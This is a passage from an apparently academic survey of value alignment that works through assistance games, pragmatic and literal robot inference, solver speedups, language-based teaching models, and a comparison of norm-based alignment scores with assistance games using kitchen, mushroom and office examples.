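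Let b be the robot's belief about θ. The central quantity is Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the best the team can expect from state s if the human takes action aᴴ, the robot takes action aᴿ and the human's goal is θ. It depends on b because a robot with the wrong belief will help less later on. The human can't see b, but the model assumes she can work it out or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and treats her errors as part of the noise in her choices. The model also assumes she sees the robot's action before choosing her own, since people can usually tell what a robot arm is about to do once it starts to move.

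The first equation is the human's noisy choice:

(1) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

This is Boltzmann rationality again, except that Q now includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief.

The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule, using her choice probabilities as the likelihood:

(2) b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

A robot that uses this update is pragmatic. In linguistics, a pragmatic listener considers why the speaker chose those words. A literal robot would use the same rule but assume that the human makes choices with the same probabilities as an expert demonstrator.

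The robot then picks the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the goals she might have and the replies she might make:

(3) πᴿ(s, b) = the aᴿ that maximises Σ Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ), summed over aᴴ and θ

Unlike her, the robot makes no random errors.

The last equation is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

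(4) Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[Q′(s′, b′, aᴴ′, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ)]

Primes mark the next step. The average E runs over the next state and over her next action, which again follows equation (1).

The four equations are circular. How good it is for her to chop tomatoes depends on what the robot will believe afterwards. By equation (2), that depends on how likely each kind of cook was to chop tomatoes. By equation (1), this likelihood depends on how good chopping tomatoes is for each of them, which was the original question. In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating beliefs is fixed in advance, but here it depends on the values that the solver is trying to compute.

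Working backwards in time makes the circular dependency manageable by confining it to one step at a time. At the last step nothing follows, so Q is the reward and beliefs are irrelevant. One step earlier, the values Q′ on the right of equation (4) are already known for every state and belief, so the only unknowns are the values at that step, which must be consistent with the belief update they produce. The solver finds such values, stores them, and moves back another step. Fisac and colleagues ran this procedure on a grid of possible beliefs.

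### Waiting as a signal

The simplest demonstration uses the soup and the salad. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée the tomatoes and toast the bread, so the human can't finish either meal alone. She wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She does nothing on the second turn.

A pragmatic robot takes this as a sign that she wants soup, since a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and the team completes the soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and plans just as carefully, but it fails to infer the right meal because it assumes that she behaves as if the robot already knew her goal. On that assumption, a person who wanted salad might well leave the spinach to the robot.

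For example, a simplified game has two moves left. The tomatoes are chopped and the bread is toasted, but no spinach has been chopped. The human either chops spinach or waits, and then the robot makes the final move. Soup requires the robot to purée the tomatoes, and salad requires one of them to chop the spinach. The robot assigns a probability of 0.25 to soup, success has a reward of 1, and β is 5.

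| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that she waits if she wants soup | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Assumed chance that she waits if she wants salad | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Belief in soup after she waits | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Robot's final move | chops spinach | purées tomatoes |

The difference is in the second row. For the literal robot, a salad lover gets her meal whether she waits or not, so each choice has probability 0.5. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the belief in soup can never exceed 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.40. The pragmatic robot will purée the tomatoes if she waits, which would ruin a salad, so a salad lover almost never waits. That in turn justifies the purée. (The equations also have another solution here, in which waiting means nothing and the robot chops the spinach.)

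Waiting is informative only because she could have done something useful instead. It is also a strange thing to do in a demonstration, and a robot that merely copied her would learn to wait.

### Four recipes

Fisac and colleagues also solved the kitchen game with four recipes and a uniform starting belief. They calculated how often a pedagogic human and pragmatic robot cook the right meal, compared with an expert human and literal robot.

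| Human's choices | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 both pairs do badly. A successful meal is worth 1, so an action that guarantees success is only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as one that guarantees failure. A person this erratic ruins many meals herself, and the robot can learn little from her actions about what she wants. At β = 5 the ratio is about 148, and the second pair succeeds more than twice as often as the first. A pedagogic human with a β of only 2.5 does about as well with her pragmatic partner as a flawless expert does with a literal partner.

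The comparison changes both players at once, so it can't show whether the gain comes from the human's teaching or the robot's interpretation. It also pairs each robot with exactly the human it expects. Separating the effects of teaching and interpretation takes a larger set of experiments, which required a faster solver.

### A faster way to solve the game

Malik and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, addressed the main obstacle to solving assistance games, the coordinator's exponentially long list of decision rules for the human. Most of those rules are silly. For example, the best plan would never include a rule that tells a person who wants soup to make a sandwich.

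Their method uses conditional plans, which give the robot an action to take now and a further plan for each action the human might take in reply. For example, the robot could prepare meat now, then bread if the human prepares bread, more tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes, and nothing if she prepares meat. Such a plan is a pair σ = (aᴿ, v), where aᴿ is the robot's action now and v(aᴴ) is the plan that follows the human's action aᴴ. The solver records the plan's expected reward, α_σ(s), for every hidden state s, which consists of a world state and a goal.

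Once the robot's plan is fixed, the human's problem is easy. She knows her goal and can work out what the robot will do after each of her actions, so the value of each action to her is

Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′), summed over next states s′.

The modified Bellman update assumes that she takes the best one:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ)

The exponential factor disappears because a soup lover's best response to a given plan doesn't depend on a salad lover's. The old method tried every combination of their choices, while the new one finds the best choice for each separately. With ten recipes and four actions, the new method makes 10 × 4 = 40 comparisons in each world state instead of trying more than a million decision rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the shortcut never discards the optimal policy.

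The update also removes the circular dependence between values and beliefs. The human's best reply depends on what the robot will do, which the plan specifies, so the solver can calculate that reply without using the robot's belief. The solver uses the belief only at the end, to weight the different goals when it picks the plan with the highest average reward.

To model a fallible human, one replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each. The weights may follow the Boltzmann formula or any other model in which her choices depend on the values Qᴴ. Fisac and colleagues' method allowed only the Boltzmann formula.

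With two ingredients, Malik and colleagues measured these times for finding the robot's optimal policy:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method is about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding ingredients increases computing time more than adding recipes does, because it gives both players more possible actions. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

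The game's length remains a problem. If the human has four possible actions and there are N plans for the remaining steps, a robot with four actions has 4 × N⁴ plans when the game is one step longer. Four one-step plans become 1,024 two-step plans and more than four trillion three-step plans, before the solver discards the inferior ones. For larger games, Malik and colleagues put the same update into approximate solvers that sample possible futures or consider only some beliefs. These solvers handled a kitchen with about 10¹⁰ states and a simulated Mars rover that has to learn which rocks a scientist values. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes such planning as still too slow to run while a robot is working, and avoids it only for a special class of games.

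The faster solver found another case in which the human waits. In the kitchen, she wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or soup (two of tomatoes, one of bread and one of meat), and the robot begins with the meat. Under the optimal policy, she then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Preparing bread would be useful, but it would leave the robot unsure which dish she wants. Her waiting is a credible signal if the game lasts two turns, because she and the robot can then prepare four units between them. Soup needs all four and a sandwich needs three, so only someone who wants a sandwich can skip a turn and still finish the dish.

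### When the human does not teach

With games of this size, Malik and colleagues could pair each kind of robot with each kind of human. They used three ingredients and four recipes, and varied whether the human taught, whether she chose perfectly or noisily, and what the robot assumed about both. The pairs made the right meal at these rates.

| Actual human | Pragmatic robot, expects perfect choices | Pragmatic robot, expects noise | Literal robot, expects perfect choices | Literal robot, expects noise |
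|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, perfect choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy choices | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Does not teach, perfect choices | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Does not teach, noisy choices | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The results in the table vary much more with the human than with the robot. When the human teaches, the average over all four robots is above 90%, even if her choices are noisy. When she doesn't teach, the average is 70% if she chooses perfectly and 41% if her choices are noisy. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching by the human is important for value alignment and makes the pair more robust to her mistakes. They found the same pattern with ten simulated humans, including some with an irrational preference for waiting.

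But in the table, a literal robot that expects perfect choices does just as well with a teaching human as a pragmatic robot does. When the human neither teaches nor chooses well, the literal robot that expects noise does best, and it is the only one with a correct model of her. Much of the gap between 46% and 97% in the earlier experiment may therefore come from the human's behavior, although the two kitchens differ and Malik and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran.

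An experiment on people supports the idea that teaching helps even a robot that does not expect it. In *Showing versus Doing*, which first appeared in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked participants either to do a task or to show someone else how it works. People changed their behaviour when teaching, in the way a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Standard IRL algorithms learned better from the demonstrations meant to teach.

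### Twelve people and a virtual robot

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study to see whether real people teach a robot. Each participant worked with two virtual robots, one trained on the assistance game and one trained with IRL, in a kitchen with three ingredients. The experimenters gave the participant a recipe to make, and the robot had to work out which recipe. The game lasted two turns, so nobody could finish without the robot's help. Participants played once with each robot at each of four levels of difficulty, from two possible recipes to five. The experimenters reversed the order of the robots in half of the design.

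Averaged over all levels, the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot was significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, nine found it easier to work with, and it got higher ratings on every questionnaire measure, including fluency, trust and capability.

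This evidence is thin. The performance advantage comes from one level of difficulty, where each robot played twelve games. Ten of the participants were men, ten had a technical background, and all were between 18 and 25. The experimenters also told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would watch them do the task. Those labels could have affected how people played and which robot they liked. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" in the body of the paper, though they refer to strong evidence in the appendix. They note that people may find it harder to teach in a longer task, and that a technical background may have helped participants understand what the robots were doing.

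The participants' own descriptions are perhaps the most useful result. Many said they behaved similarly with both robots. One explained that with either robot she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If that is typical, people teach a robot even after hearing that it does not expect to be taught, and standard IRL models them poorly by treating them as expert demonstrators.

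### Teaching in words

All these kitchen examples are artificial in that the human cannot or will not say what she wants. Most people would just ask the robot for soup. The robot would still have to infer some of what they want, because people leave a lot out when they speak, and what they choose to mention depends on what they think the listener needs.

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) modelled this with a speaker who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. They started from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory of language with the same structure as Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching. In this framework, if Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she did not eat them all, because otherwise she would have said "all". The framework usually assumes that the speaker wants to inform. Sumers and colleagues instead assume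 that she wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible, the same change that Fisac and colleagues made to the model of teaching.

There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots are worth +1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. A mushroom's reward is the sum, so a spotted green one is worth 3. The tourist sees a patch with three different kinds, picks one, and moves on to the next patch. The guide knows the rewards and sees the first patch, but not the later ones.

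She can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is worth +2". If the instructed mushroom is absent, a literal listener picks at random. Given a description, the listener chooses noisily according to what is now known about the rewards. The guide's utility for an utterance u is

U(u) = (1/H) · (reward in the present patch) + (1 − 1/H) · (average reward in a future patch),

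where the horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will visit without further advice. It measures the listener's autonomy.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). With the noise level that Sumers and colleagues use for the listener (β = 3), the average reward per patch works out as follows:

| What the guide says | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
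|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| "Spots are worth +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

If the tourist will visit only this patch, the instruction is best. At H = 4, the best advice is about green mushrooms, although none are in sight. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift in simulations over all 84 possible patches: instructions were better for a closely supervised listener, and descriptions were better for one who has to act alone.

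The last row shows a weakness of the model, which predicts more lying than people actually do. At H = 2, the guide does best by lying, because exaggeration makes a noisy listener pay more attention to spots. Sumers and colleagues asked online participants to advise 28 tourists each, choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions, and kept 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people. Participants preferred instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at longer horizons, as predicted, but they regularly chose a true statement over a more profitable false one.

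Sumers and colleagues then used the advice to test several listeners. A pragmatic listener infers the reward weights w from an utterance u by asking which weights would have led a helpful guide to say it in state s. If the guide's horizon is unknown, the listener considers every possibility:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w), summed over H

An instruction then suggests that the guide was thinking only of this patch, so the listener generalises cautiously, whereas a description suggests that the guide was thinking ahead.

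| Listener | Average reward in future patches | Reward lost over 25 choices while learning |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The best possible reward is 1.75. All the pragmatic listeners did better than the literal one, mostly because of instructions, which a literal listener can't apply to any other mushroom. For future rewards, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, because participants did not follow the theory exactly. This result is more favourable to pragmatic listeners than the kitchen table was, and it comes from real people's choices. The test is still narrow, with one utterance per tourist and words whose meanings both sides already share.

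*Show or Tell?* (2020) compared people who taught by demonstration with people who taught in a chat. Demonstrations reliably conveyed roughly which objects were valuable but missed finer differences. Language was more precise when it worked, but it depended more on what the teacher and learner could both see. Later systems combine the two. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a system that infers a person's goal from both her actions and her possibly ambiguous instructions. It uses a language model to score how likely she would be to say those words if she had a given goal.

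Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply a similar idea to a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "stay away" does not specify what to avoid, and a curved path alone could have many explanations. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one, infers that the demonstrator meant the laptop, and marks the other objects as irrelevant to the reward. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ways of combining language with IRL and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

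Language models also make the menus unnecessary. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had people and programs learn ten simple video games with the help of written advice from earlier players. To interpret a message such as "avoid yellow at all cost!", their program uses a language model to estimate how likely a player would be to write it if they believed each candidate set of rules. The program then applies Bayes' rule, as in equation (2). The advice helped both people and programs avoid risky moves and make key discoveries sooner. The learner here infers how the game works, including how to win it, which is broader than inferring another person's taste.

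People who speak freely can also ask for something outside a list of four recipes. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) therefore uses a language model to propose, revise and discard candidate goals during a conversation, instead of starting from a fixed set Θ.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models the whole conversation as an assistance game. The state includes everything said so far, θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language, and the reward subtracts a penalty for the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong help. Earlier solvers, including that of Malik and colleagues, cannot handle such a game. The new method keeps a short list of possible intents, uses a language model to judge how well each fits the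 conversation, and simulates how much better the assistant would do after an answer. The assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

In the kitchen, suppose the robot believes in soup with probability 0.64. Acting at once succeeds 64% of the time, so a question that settles the matter is worth asking if it costs less than 0.36. But suppose that she could correct any mistake at a cost of 0.2. Acting first would then be worth 1 − 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.93 on average, so even a question that costs only 0.1 would be a waste of her time. (Puréed tomatoes are unfortunately hard to correct.)

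On simulated household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Language models asked for fewer clarifications the longer they reasoned before replying.

In this version, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fix the user's policy in advance and have a language model play the user. The simulated user answers questions and corrects mistakes but, unlike the cook in equation (1), does not plan her words around what the assistant believes. This makes the problem manageable for free conversation, but it leaves out the strategic teaching that distinguished the original game from ordinary inference.

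## One example scored by both kinds of definition

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They think the view of alignment as coordinating objective functions probably comes from the paper on assistance games by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They considered Serramia and colleagues' definition, which is about preferring some norms to others, "far removed from the others in the literature".

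Set side by side, the norm score and the assistance game differ on nearly everything except the name of the problem.

| | Norm score | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What is aligned | A rule or a set of rules | A robot's policy, paired with a human's |
| Who knows the values | The designer, who writes them down as a formula | The human, while the robot has only a belief |
| What the human's actions do | Move the society from state to state | Change the world and also reveal her goal |
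| How many people count | Any number, once someone chooses how to combine their preferences | One |
| Who uses the result | A rule-maker choosing between rules | A robot choosing its next action |
| What success means | The rules lead to states that people prefer | The pair earns the highest expected reward |

The conflict in the first row is smaller than it looks. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) treats norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. An action either complies with a norm or doesn't, but it can promote a value to any degree. A system can use both by choosing the action with the highest value among those the norms allow. But the norms may rule out valuable behaviour or fail to promote the values they are supposed to serve, so they need to be evaluated too. The norm score is a way to evaluate them, while the assistance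 game deals with choosing well among the actions they allow.

### The score as an average reward

The two definitions also share some arithmetic. The degree of alignment adds up the preference Prf over every step of every path and divides by the number of steps. Suppose that Prf is the reward from an assistance game, divided by a constant c that is large enough to keep it between −1 and 1:

Prf(s, s′) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) / c

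If all paths are equally likely, the degree of alignment is then the average undiscounted reward per step, divided by c. Dividing by c does not change any ranking. Prf depends only on two states, so the state description must include everything the reward depends on, such as who did the work.

Reinforcement learning has long used this average as an objective. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes it as an alternative to discounting that is often useful in tasks that never end. Assistance games usually discount, but the two objectives are closely related. As *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains, multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, which should approach the plain average as γ approaches 1. If the rewards alternate between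 1 and 0 forever, the weighted average is 0.526 for γ = 0.9 and 0.503 for γ = 0.99, and the plain average is 0.5.

The two objectives can still differ in how they weigh the timing of rewards. Ten rewards of 1 followed by zeros forever have a weighted average of 0.65 for γ = 0.9, but a plain average of 0. Over an endless run, no finite stretch affects the plain average, including the time a robot spends learning what someone wants. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the two objectives give the same rankings.

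Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same link within the multi-agent tradition. They define a trajectory's alignment with a value as the undiscounted sum of that value's reward over its steps. In their example, a driver can take a city route, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or a highway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway. The city route scores higher only if efficiency counts more than about 2.67 times as much. To choose the driver's preferred route, a robot chauffeur would only need to learn whether the ratio is above or below 2.67.

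Even with identical rewards, the definitions put them to different uses. The norm score takes a rule and a known reward and returns a number. Solving an assistance game, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* formulates it, means finding the pair of policies that maximises

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

where the average E also runs over the goals that the human might have.

### Two rules for the office robot

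The office example is small enough to score both ways, though neither Sierra and colleagues nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this comparison. As before, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q.

There are 3³ = 27 rules that tell the robot how to respond to her three possible actions. Two of them are enough here:

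- Rule A, the copying rule: the robot makes more of what she made. It makes 90 staples after two staples, 50 of each after one of each, and 90 paperclips after two paperclips.
- Rule B, the fixed rule: the robot always makes 50 of each.

In an assistance game, these are robot policies. They also fit the multi-agent definition of a norm, because each determines what follows from her action. An ordinary regulation could produce the fixed rule. For example, if there were a quota of 50 on each product, only one of the robot's three options would comply.

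Let the state record how many paperclips and staples a person has, and let Prf be the reward she gains in a step divided by 92, the largest total reward anyone can get. A person with θ = 0.2 values a staple four times as much as a paperclip. Her total reward before dividing by 92 is as follows.

| She makes | Copying rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 73.6 | 51.6 |
| 1 of each | 51.0 | 51.0 |
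| 2 paperclips | 18.4 | 50.4 |
| Average of the three | 47.7 | 51.0 |

Each rule allows three paths, one for each of her actions, and the norm score in its basic form gives them equal weight. The averages in the last row do not depend on θ:

Copying rule: [92(1 − θ) + 51 + 92θ] / 3 = 143/3 ≈ 47.7

Fixed rule: [(52 − 2θ) + 51 + (50 + 2θ)] / 3 = 51

Whatever her taste in stationery, the fixed rule is better aligned with it.

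Now suppose that θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that she chooses the action that gives her the highest total for her θ under the rule in force. Under the copying rule, she makes one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 and otherwise makes two of her favourite. The average total is about 69.3, compared with 69.0 if she gave expert demonstrations. Under the fixed rule, nothing she does affects the robot, so she makes two of her favourite. These are worth 1.5 to her on average, and the average total is 51.5.

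The degree of alignment divides these totals by the two steps and by 92.

| How she chooses | Total, copying rule | Total, fixed rule | Alignment, copying rule | Alignment, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action equally likely | 47.7 | 51.0 | 0.259 | 0.277 |
| Acts on her θ | 69.3 | 51.5 | 0.376 | 0.280 |

The ranking reverses, but not for a person with θ between 4/9 and 5/9, who does at least as well under the fixed rule even if she acts on her θ. She gains at most 0.11 from the fixed rule, whereas someone who cares only about staples gets 92 under the copying rule and 52 under the fixed one.

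### Why the ranking reverses

When her three actions are equally likely whatever she wants, they contain no information about θ, and the copying rule makes the robot imitate a random choice. A robot that has no rule and picks one of its three options at random would also get an average total of 143/3, so the copying rule's relative alignment compared with no rule is zero.

This penalises any rule that makes the robot respond to her. With equal weights, the robot's part of the total is the average value of its three responses. That average can't exceed the value of the best response, which the robot could make every time without looking at her. So in this game, no rule that uses her action can score higher than the best rule that ignores it. In the kitchen, though, the most useful thing for the robot to do depends on what she has already chopped.

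If she acts on her θ, her action is the robot's only source of information about it. A robot that ignores her can do no better than the fixed rule, since the mean of θ is 0.5 and 50 of each is worth more than 90 of either at that value. Her information is therefore worth the difference between 69.3 and 51.5, or about 17.8. The fixed rule still gets 74% of the best possible total, more than the roughly 63% guaranteed by the algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, although that guarantee has to hold in much harder games.

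She doesn't need to be very consistent for the copying rule to do better. If she sometimes picks an action at random and otherwise acts on her θ, the fixed rule does better on average only if she picks at random more than 84% of the time.

### Weighting the paths by probability

This example does not refute the norm score. Sierra and colleagues, like Barez and Torr, allow paths to be weighted by their probability. Montes and Sierra already define alignment as an expected value, and in their model the transitions depend on how agents make decisions as well as on the norms. If their semantics function grades the final state by its total reward divided by 92, and the simulated person acts on her θ, the copying rule scores 0.75 and the fixed rule 0.56, so the two kinds of definition no longer disagree.

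But the weights have to be the right ones. A designer might watch many people use the copying rule and count what they make. If their θs are uniform, about 44.6% make two staples, 44.6% make two paperclips and 10.9% make one of each. Suppose the designer applies these frequencies to every person, regardless of θ. The average total under the copying rule is then

(41/92) × 92(1 − θ) + (10/92) × 51 + (41/92) × 92θ ≈ 46.5,

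which is even lower than with equal weights. The fixed rule still gets 51. The frequencies are accurate, but they leave out the connection between what a person wants and what she does.

So the probability of each path has to depend on her θ. It must also depend on the rule, because someone with θ = 0.49 makes one of each under the copying rule and two staples under the fixed rule. Sierra and colleagues define alignment for a particular agent, so using that agent's own probabilities is a natural reading of their proposal. With these probabilities as weights, the score averaged over θ and multiplied by 2 × 92 equals J for the office game without discounting. The designer then needs a model of how people with different values behave, as a robot does for inverse reinforcement learning.

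### What the weights cannot supply

Prf contains θ, which the probability weights do not determine, so someone has to supply it before the norm score can be calculated. Montes and Sierra have the designer do this, and they say their method cannot work with values that nobody has yet made concrete.

A designer who knows θ hardly needs the copying rule. For the person with θ = 0.2, the rule "always make 90 staples" gives a total of 73.6 if she acts on her θ, the same as the copying rule. If the designer could choose the best constant rule for each person, the average total would be about 69.28, compared with 69.27 for the copying rule. So in this example, a robot that sees one action by the human can do almost as well as one whose designer knew her θ.

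A designer who doesn't know θ can still calculate the score as a function of θ. With her actions equally likely, "always make 90 staples" gives a total of 91 − 90θ, which beats the fixed rule only if θ is below 4/9. The designer could choose between them by averaging over a prior for θ. But a designer who does that and also looks for the best response to a person who acts on her θ is solving an assistance game.

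The game requires a human who knows θ and wants the robot to succeed. Fisac and colleagues call rationality and prior coordination "nontrivial assumptions" when people are involved, and cooperation is another. If the person at the machine wanted the owner of the stationery to get as little as possible, the copying rule would give the owner an average total of 23, compared with 50.5 under the fixed rule. Even without malice, the copying rule does worse than the fixed rule if a stranger with unrelated tastes makes the first two items. The average is then 46.5, the same as with the population frequencies.

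The fixed rule never gives less than 50, whatever people do and whatever θ is, while the copying rule can give 0. A rule-maker who has to plan for tax evaders may reasonably prefer the fixed rule. The norm score does not require anyone in the society to share the designer's aims, so it can evaluate a society that includes evaders if the simulation models them.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes misalignment to wrongly specified objectives and to differences in information between people and AI systems. The assistance game addresses one such difference, the robot's ignorance of what the human wants. The norm score offers no protection against a wrongly specified objective, as the frozen honest poor in the tax society showed. The game reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a designer must still specify the possible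 values of θ and the reward each one implies.

Both definitions also have trouble if no θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If some values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no true utility function for the robot to find.

Suppose nothing fixes how many staples a paperclip is worth. The norm score can then treat the products as two values and report a separate result for each. If her three actions are equally likely, the copying rule yields an average of 47.7 paperclips and 47.7 staples, and the fixed rule yields 51 of each, so the fixed rule is better on both counts and we don't need θ to compare them. But if she makes two staples, the copying rule leads to 92 staples and no paperclips, and the fixed rule to 52 staples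 and 50 paperclips. Neither outcome is better on both counts, and a rule-maker would have to choose between them without a formula. The standard assistance game can't list the options this way, because neither player can compare two actions without a single reward.

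## What happens when people do not teach as the robot expects

In the office, the better of the two rules depended on how the person chose her first two items. Whether a pragmatic or a literal robot is the better choice also depends on how she behaves. A pragmatic robot infers things she did not mean to convey if she is just doing the task, while a literal robot misses some of what she is trying to convey if she is teaching.

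Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a person who isn't teaching for a teacher, or the reverse. In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who isn't teaching takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, everyone keeps to the pavement.

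Suppose the robot starts with a 0.5 belief that the grass is off limits, and she takes the pavement. A literal robot's belief rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was only walking to work, the pragmatic robot is wrong one time in three.

### The case for a literal robot

Let U(human, robot) be the average payoff that a pair shares. The literal robot is the best response to a human who does not teach, and the pragmatic robot is the best response to one who does. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff,

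U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, pragmatic).

The left inequality holds because the pragmatic robot does at least as well with a teacher as any other robot, and the right one holds because the literal robot does at least as well with a non-teacher as any other robot. The middle inequality needs only the assumption that teaching a literal robot does not make the pair worse off, so the human can be irrational in any other way.

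The literal robot has the better worst case, so a cautious designer would choose it. But the designer can't choose whether people teach. The pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one with people who teach, and no better with people who don't. The ranking doesn't show which difference is larger, so a designer who expects most people to teach could reasonably choose the pragmatic robot.

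### Sixty people and some coloured tiles

The stronger evidence comes from people. Milli and Dragan reused data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants moved around a grid. They earned 10 points for reaching the goal, and each point was worth two cents. The other tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, so there were 2³ = 8 possible sets of rules. Some participants simply played. The others knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours, and some walked in loops over safe tiles.

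Each simulated robot watched a demonstration and guessed which of the eight sets of rules was true. The literal robot assumed Boltzmann-rational play. The pragmatic robot assumed that people also valued raising a literal robot's belief in the true rules. Its model of people used settings that earlier work had matched to this kind of behaviour.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with non-teachers did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers. Surprisingly, even with teachers, the pragmatic robot guessed slightly less accurately than the literal one. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did in simulations with artificial teachers.

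Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach do not all teach as the model expects. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers, while the non-teaching model was the better fit for 89.7% of the non-teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with those proportions, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and not teaching from one action to the next. The pragmatic robot still reached 97% when everyone had the same half-and-half mixture, but it fell to 90% again when they estimated a separate mixture for each person.

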